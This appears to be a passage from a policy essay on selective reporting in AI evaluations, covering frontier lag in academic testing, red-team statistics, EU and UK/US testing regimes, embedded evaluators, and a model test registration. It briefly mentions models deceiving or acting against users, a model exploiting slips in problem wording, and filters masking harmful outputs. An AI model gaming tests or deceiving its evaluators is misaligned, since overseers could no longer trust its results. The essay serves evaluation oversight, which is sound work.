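Researchers outside AI companies often make the opposite error and test a model well below the best one available. In *Frontier Lag*, a preregistered audit, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models. They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's model was 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap grew by about four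 points a year.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full reported when the researchers had run their tests. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the models were still behind, but the median gap was much smaller, at 3.52 points.

A weak setup can lower the score further. Researchers may use a cheaper model from the same family, turn off its extended reasoning or give it no tools. If nine such choices each reduce a system's ability by 5% and the losses multiply, 63% of the ability remains. At 10% each, 39% remains. These figures are only illustrative, because real losses can partly offset one another. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on.

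Readers may take the results as evidence about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" as a whole rather than the models tested. If a cheap model without tools fails at medical diagnosis, the experiment shows only that this setup failed. It doesn't support the claim that "AI cannot diagnose patients", which covers every available system, just as one success wouldn't establish a success rate.

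Gringras and Salahshoor don't accuse researchers of bad faith, since publication delays or lack of access to better models could explain the pattern. They didn't repeat any of the experiments with better models, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change. But someone who wanted AI to look weak could deliberately choose an old model, and readers would struggle to tell this from an innocent choice.

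### What organisers can and can't close

Organisers can control what happens inside their own test, but they have much less power over what a company does before it enters.

| Entrant's choice | What organisers can do alone | What they can't do without access or compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | Allow one attempt on new problems and check who owns each account | Count practice runs on the company's own computers |
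| Version submitted | Publish every version's score and retest the winner | Learn how many versions the company tested privately |
| Grader | Grade every entry blind | Make a company submit its answers for grading |
| Withdrawal | Require entry before releasing the problems and publish every grade | Make a company report informal attempts made later |
| Staying out | Buy access to public systems and run them | Test unreleased systems |
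| Weak setup | Run the best public model with tools and reasoning on | Learn which settings the developer knows to work best |

Companies can voluntarily give testers the access they lack, but those that expect to do badly have the least reason to agree. Customers and funders can refuse to rely on a system that has no independent score, though this puts little pressure on a company that is not yet selling the system. A government could make testing compulsory, but it would have to enforce the requirement, and US regulators have largely failed to enforce the reporting of clinical trials.

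## What regulators, evaluators and scientific bodies could require

A public body that requires a test has to decide which results count, based on what it wants to know. If it wants to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, one success may be enough, however many times the model failed first. But it needs to know how often the model succeeds to judge whether it is reliable enough to check prescriptions, or whether it almost always refuses dangerous requests.

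A developer wants a high score when it advertises a model's ability and a low one when a regulator asks about danger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example in which a model averages 47.3% on a test under ordinary conditions and scores 63.7% with extra software, a larger budget and the best of five answers. A company could truthfully print the higher figure in an advertisement and the lower one in a safety report. A rule that requires only "the score" would allow both, so *STREAM* says most reports will likely need to include the average and the maximum, along with the number of runs and the results under other conditions.

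How much a clean safety test proves depends on how rare the harm is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a risky model with one that does harm half as often. The table converts Kaur's results for a test of 520 prompts into changes in the odds.

| Risky model's rate of harm | After no harmful outputs | After one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times better odds that the model is the safer one | 6.8 times better odds that it is the safer one |
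| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times better odds that it is the safer one | 1.5 times better odds that it is the risky one |
| 1 in 100,000 | Almost no change | 2 times better odds that it is the risky one |

In the top row, even a test with one harmful output is reassuring, because the risky model would have produced about five. In the bottom row, a clean test provides almost no evidence of safety. Kaur calculates that if the risky model does harm less than about 1.4 times in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful output can't double the odds that a model is the safer one. A skilled attack can be much more informative. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine.

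The table is about rates. One reproducible example is enough to show that the model can produce the harmful output at all, but no number of prompts that fail to elicit that output can rule it out.

All these figures assume that the developer reports every run. A model that does harm on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of doing none in a test of 300 prompts. If its developer runs the test 20 times in private, the chance of at least one clean run is about 63%, and the developer could report only that run.

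### Legal duties in the EU, voluntary tests in Britain and America

The clearest legal duty comes from the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for large-scale risks with up-to-date methods and to document the tests. From August 2026 the Act lets the European Commission demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

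A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signatories define risk levels in advance by what a model can do, and normally send the Commission's AI Office a report before releasing a model. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless they qualify for an exception.

For each relevant test, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so a company can't show only the reassuring ones. But if 10% of the outputs were alarming, all five samples would look harmless 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need 29 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one alarming output.

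These rules are about danger. They don't require a company that announces ten proofs to say how many problems it tried.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Neither had the legal power to demand unreleased models when it was founded, so both have relied on agreements with developers. They can test downloadable models without permission, as the American centre did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. But a developer that keeps its model private can decline testing if it expects a bad result.

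### Reporting standards for safety tests

STREAM and *Evaluation Cards* are voluntary guidance. STREAM gives an example of how a developer could register its interpretation of a safety test. Before testing, a hypothetical developer tells the British and American institutes that it will move its model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. Two of these conditions are that the model improves novices' performance by 30 percentage points or more and that attackers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. The developer then can't raise the threshold after seeing the results without the institutes knowing.

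STREAM only requires developers to say whether they registered their interpretation, so answering "no" would apparently earn full credit. A regulator that adopted STREAM should require the registration itself. It could keep the provision that lets developers change an interpretation later if they acknowledge the change, since a test can produce unexpected results.

STREAM also recommends reporting which safeguards were active during the test and how hard the testers tried to get round them. A model can look harmless only because a filter blocked its answers, and an attacker may be able to remove that filter.

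*Evaluation Cards* includes registering a test's design in its list of good practices. But the platform built on that list collects only what developers and testers are likely to publish, and leaves commitments made before a run to separate registries. Users don't have to fill in every field, because the platform's creators think compulsory forms put people off earlier schemes.

The platform's data, which cover about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, show how much is left out when reporting is optional. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test is missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same kind of result, the outsiders supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing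 to compare a developer's figure with.

### What mathematicians have asked for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) came out in June with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Alper and colleagues ask mathematicians to add a section to their papers disclosing the software and computing resources they used. They want results published in peer-reviewed publications, with press releases only in a supporting role. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", they advise policymakers to consult experts, because companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do.

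The declaration contains no recommendation to report failed attempts, so a company could follow all of its advice on disclosure and still publish only successes.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) went further in September. It is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and has nine unpaid members, all mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead. One member, Martin Hairer, acknowledges that AI companies can ignore the group's advice (Hairer, 2026, *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*).

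The group asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release a large set of results and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on September 29, AGMAI asks a company that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and to state how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve. A week later OpenAI published its 372 groups of results and said that it had drawn on the advice. The table compares the release with that advice, using OpenAI's announcement and the figures that Leech and colleagues collected.

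| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Used an unreleased model |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own, while looking into alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average for all of them |
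| Put proofs into a computer-checkable form as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total attempted, about 4,000 |
| Explain how it chose the problems | Gave no explanation |

The advice probably had some effect, since OpenAI had not published the number of problems it attempted in August. But the company followed the advice most fully where disclosure took little effort, and it rejected the first item outright. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring the group's central premise while claiming legitimacy from it.

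AGMAI's wording would also leave a company some room to choose which failed problems to count. If the company waits until it has seen the results to decide which failed problems were "of comparable difficulty", it can call the failures harder and leave them out. To avoid suspicion of doing this, it would have to rate the problems before running the model or let someone else rate them.

In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how their profession should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for partnerships with AI companies and for curated repositories of mathematics, but none of its ten top recommendations concerns failed attempts.

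### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider can't ask about a failed run without knowing it happened. In October and November 2026, two companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them, where they might learn of such runs. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its six members have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed beforehand,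 such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI's scheme is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). That review comes closest to checking for selective testing, because it covers which tests OpenAI runs and how well they work.

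Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR found the pilot much more restrictive (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The blogger thezvi agreed that it fell short of the promise but welcomed it, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

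The public knows about these limits partly because OpenAI agreed that Apollo could describe them. Every access agreement should give evaluators the right to disclose such limits. Without it, readers can't tell whether an evaluator found no problem or couldn't look for one.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) had rejected that comparison a month before the announcement, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority, because a bank can't dismiss its examiner. But METR can count unreported runs without the power to punish Anthropic, as long as it can see the runs and is free to publish the number.

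So far, the evaluators' published tasks concern safety. A company could also ask them to certify how many problems its AI attempted to get the results in its next mathematical announcement. This would take little extra work if the evaluators already had access to the logs.

### Seven tools and their costs

A government, a standards body or a mathematical society could adopt any of these tools, though only a government could compel access or impose fines.

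| Tool | What it prevents | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated registry | Changing the test or threshold after seeing the result | Staff to compare reports with entries | Developers can rehearse before registering |
| Sealed problem bank | Training or practising on the questions | Experts to keep writing new ones | Questions can leak, and outsiders can't spot faulty ones |
| Random draw | Picking favourable problems | Building and screening the full list | The result applies only to that list |
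| Right to run the tests | Hidden retries and special setups | Secure computers and skilled staff | Testers may get less out of a model than its developer can |
| Third-party logs | Leaving out failed runs | Storage and audits | A developer can use a machine outside the system |
| Publication of failures | Announcing only successes | Low if logs exist | Developers can manipulate what counts as an attempt |
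| Sanctions | Ignoring the other rules | Investigators and lawyers | They deter nobody if the regulator never uses them |

A developer can distort its success rate even if it is required to publish failures. If it wants a high rate, it can call its failed attempts "exploratory" and leave them out, and if it wants a dangerous ability to look rare, it can add hundreds of low-effort attempts that were bound to fail. The rules therefore need to define an attempt, for example as any run that receives the problem and spends more than a stated amount.

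No single claim needs all seven tools. If a company announces one proof, a registry adds little to the proof itself, and the company would only need to state how many similar problems it tried. If it advertises a success rate, it should have to register the test and let someone else draw the problems. For a dangerous ability, the regulator most needs the right to run its own tests, with sealed questions and the developer's best setup. A registry alone would be a poor safeguard in that case, because the developer could register a weak test and truthfully report that the model failed it.

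Sanctions could begin with measures milder than large fines, which US regulators have been reluctant to impose for overdue clinical trials. A registry could automatically mark a result as overdue the day after its deadline, without relying on an official who might prefer to avoid a dispute. Journals and conferences could refuse to publish success rates that lack a registration number, and government buyers could disregard them.

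Regulators can also use advertising law against false claims about success rates. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had put its accuracy on general text at 53%. The commission ordered the company to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. That case was easy because the advertised figure was wrong for the texts customers would use the detector on. It would be harder to penalise a company that published ten genuine proofs and left out its failures, unless a rule already required it to report them.

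### A completed registration

Suppose a developer wants to advertise that its system solves more than 30% of new conjectures in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. This is an invented registration for that claim.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model X proves or disproves more than 30% of newly published combinatorics conjectures without human help |
| Score the developer would prefer | High |
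| Registration date | January 4, 2027 |
| System version | Model X 4.2 with harness build 118; the registry holds the prompt and a hash of every file |
| Sampling frame | All conjectures in combinatorics papers posted from February 1 to March 31, 2027, minus any that three outside experts reject as settled or badly worded |
| Draw | 50 conjectures, no more than one per paper, using a random number that a public service will publish on April 12 |
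| Attempts | One per conjecture, run by the registry's staff; one retry after a server failure, none after a timeout |
| Budget | $200 and 24 hours per conjecture, with no internet access |
| Graders | Two specialists per answer, who don't know which system wrote it; a third settles disagreements |
| Success | A correct answer to the intended conjecture; exploiting a slip in the wording counts as a failure |
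| Threshold | 21 or more successes support the claim, 9 or fewer count against it, and 10 to 20 are inconclusive |
| Earlier tests | Three pilot runs on conjectures from 2026, with all scores attached |
| Publication | All 50 answers, grades, logs and costs on June 15, 2027, whatever the score |

The developer freezes the system before the papers in the sampling frame appear, and the experts screen the conjectures before anyone sees an answer. Neither the developer nor the registry controls the random number used for the draw.

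If the system's true success rate were 30%, it would have about a 5% chance of scoring 21 or more and a 4% chance of scoring 9 or fewer. It would reach 21 about 90% of the time if its true rate were 50%, but only 44% of the time if the rate were 40%, even though the claim would still be correct. A developer that expects a narrow margin should therefore use a larger draw.

The computing would cost at most $10,000 if no attempt needed a retry. Grading would probably cost more. Grading 50 answers would take about 77 days of specialists' time at the pace of First Proof's referees in June. The system can save some of that time by returning nothing when it has no proof.

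A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability would need different entries in its registration. Suppose a developer says that Model X can't guide a novice through making a toxin. The developer now benefits from a low score, so an outside tester should set the budget and write the prompts. The tester would try the model with its safeguards on and off, and make many attempts at each task. The registration would state what result would disprove the claim, which might be a single complete set of correct instructions. The report would give the best result as well as the average, because a would-be poisoner can also try many times.

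### Secrecy, hazards, delay and capture

Companies are likely to object that registration would expose their trade secrets. This is a fair concern for harness code and some prompts, which a registry can keep sealed and identify by their hashes. It's a weak reason to hide the number of attempts, since OpenAI has already published how many problems it tried, and a rival probably couldn't use that figure to copy a model. For harder cases, Anthropic's agreement with METR is a good example to follow. It specifies in advance what kinds of information the company can remove, and it lets the evaluator comment on each removal.

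Some questions are too dangerous to publish. A list of test questions on making a pathogen could help someone make one, and a detailed table of results could show which model to use. STREAM recommends leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government institute, and including that body's statement in the report. A registry could still publish the date, the number of questions, the threshold and a hash of the sealed file. The public has to trust the independent body's account of the rest, so having two bodies check the withheld details would be safer.

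Delay is a more serious problem for the invented registration, which takes more than five months from filing to publication. The developer may have replaced Model X by then. Most of that time is spent waiting for new papers, which a registry with a sealed bank of problems could avoid. First Proof's organisers ran all four June systems within five days. A company could also release its model in the meantime, provided it didn't advertise the success rate before the result came out.

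For dangerous abilities, some delay between test results and release is useful. STREAM asks developers to report how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release, because in some past cases they had only hours or days. A regulator could set a minimum review time.

Large companies could also use the rules to their advantage. They can afford compliance staff and send experts to the committees that write the standards, while a small university team can do neither. The duty to register should therefore depend on the claim. A small team that publishes a single proof would only have to report how many attempts it made. If the team wanted to claim a success rate, a public fund could pay for the grading.

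Evaluators can also be captured if they depend on a company for access, money or their next job. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods, which help with the problem of future jobs. To address access and money, a government could charge every large developer a fee, pay evaluators from the pool and assign them to companies. It would also need to give evaluators a legal right to continued access. They could then publish an embarrassing number of failures without risking that access.
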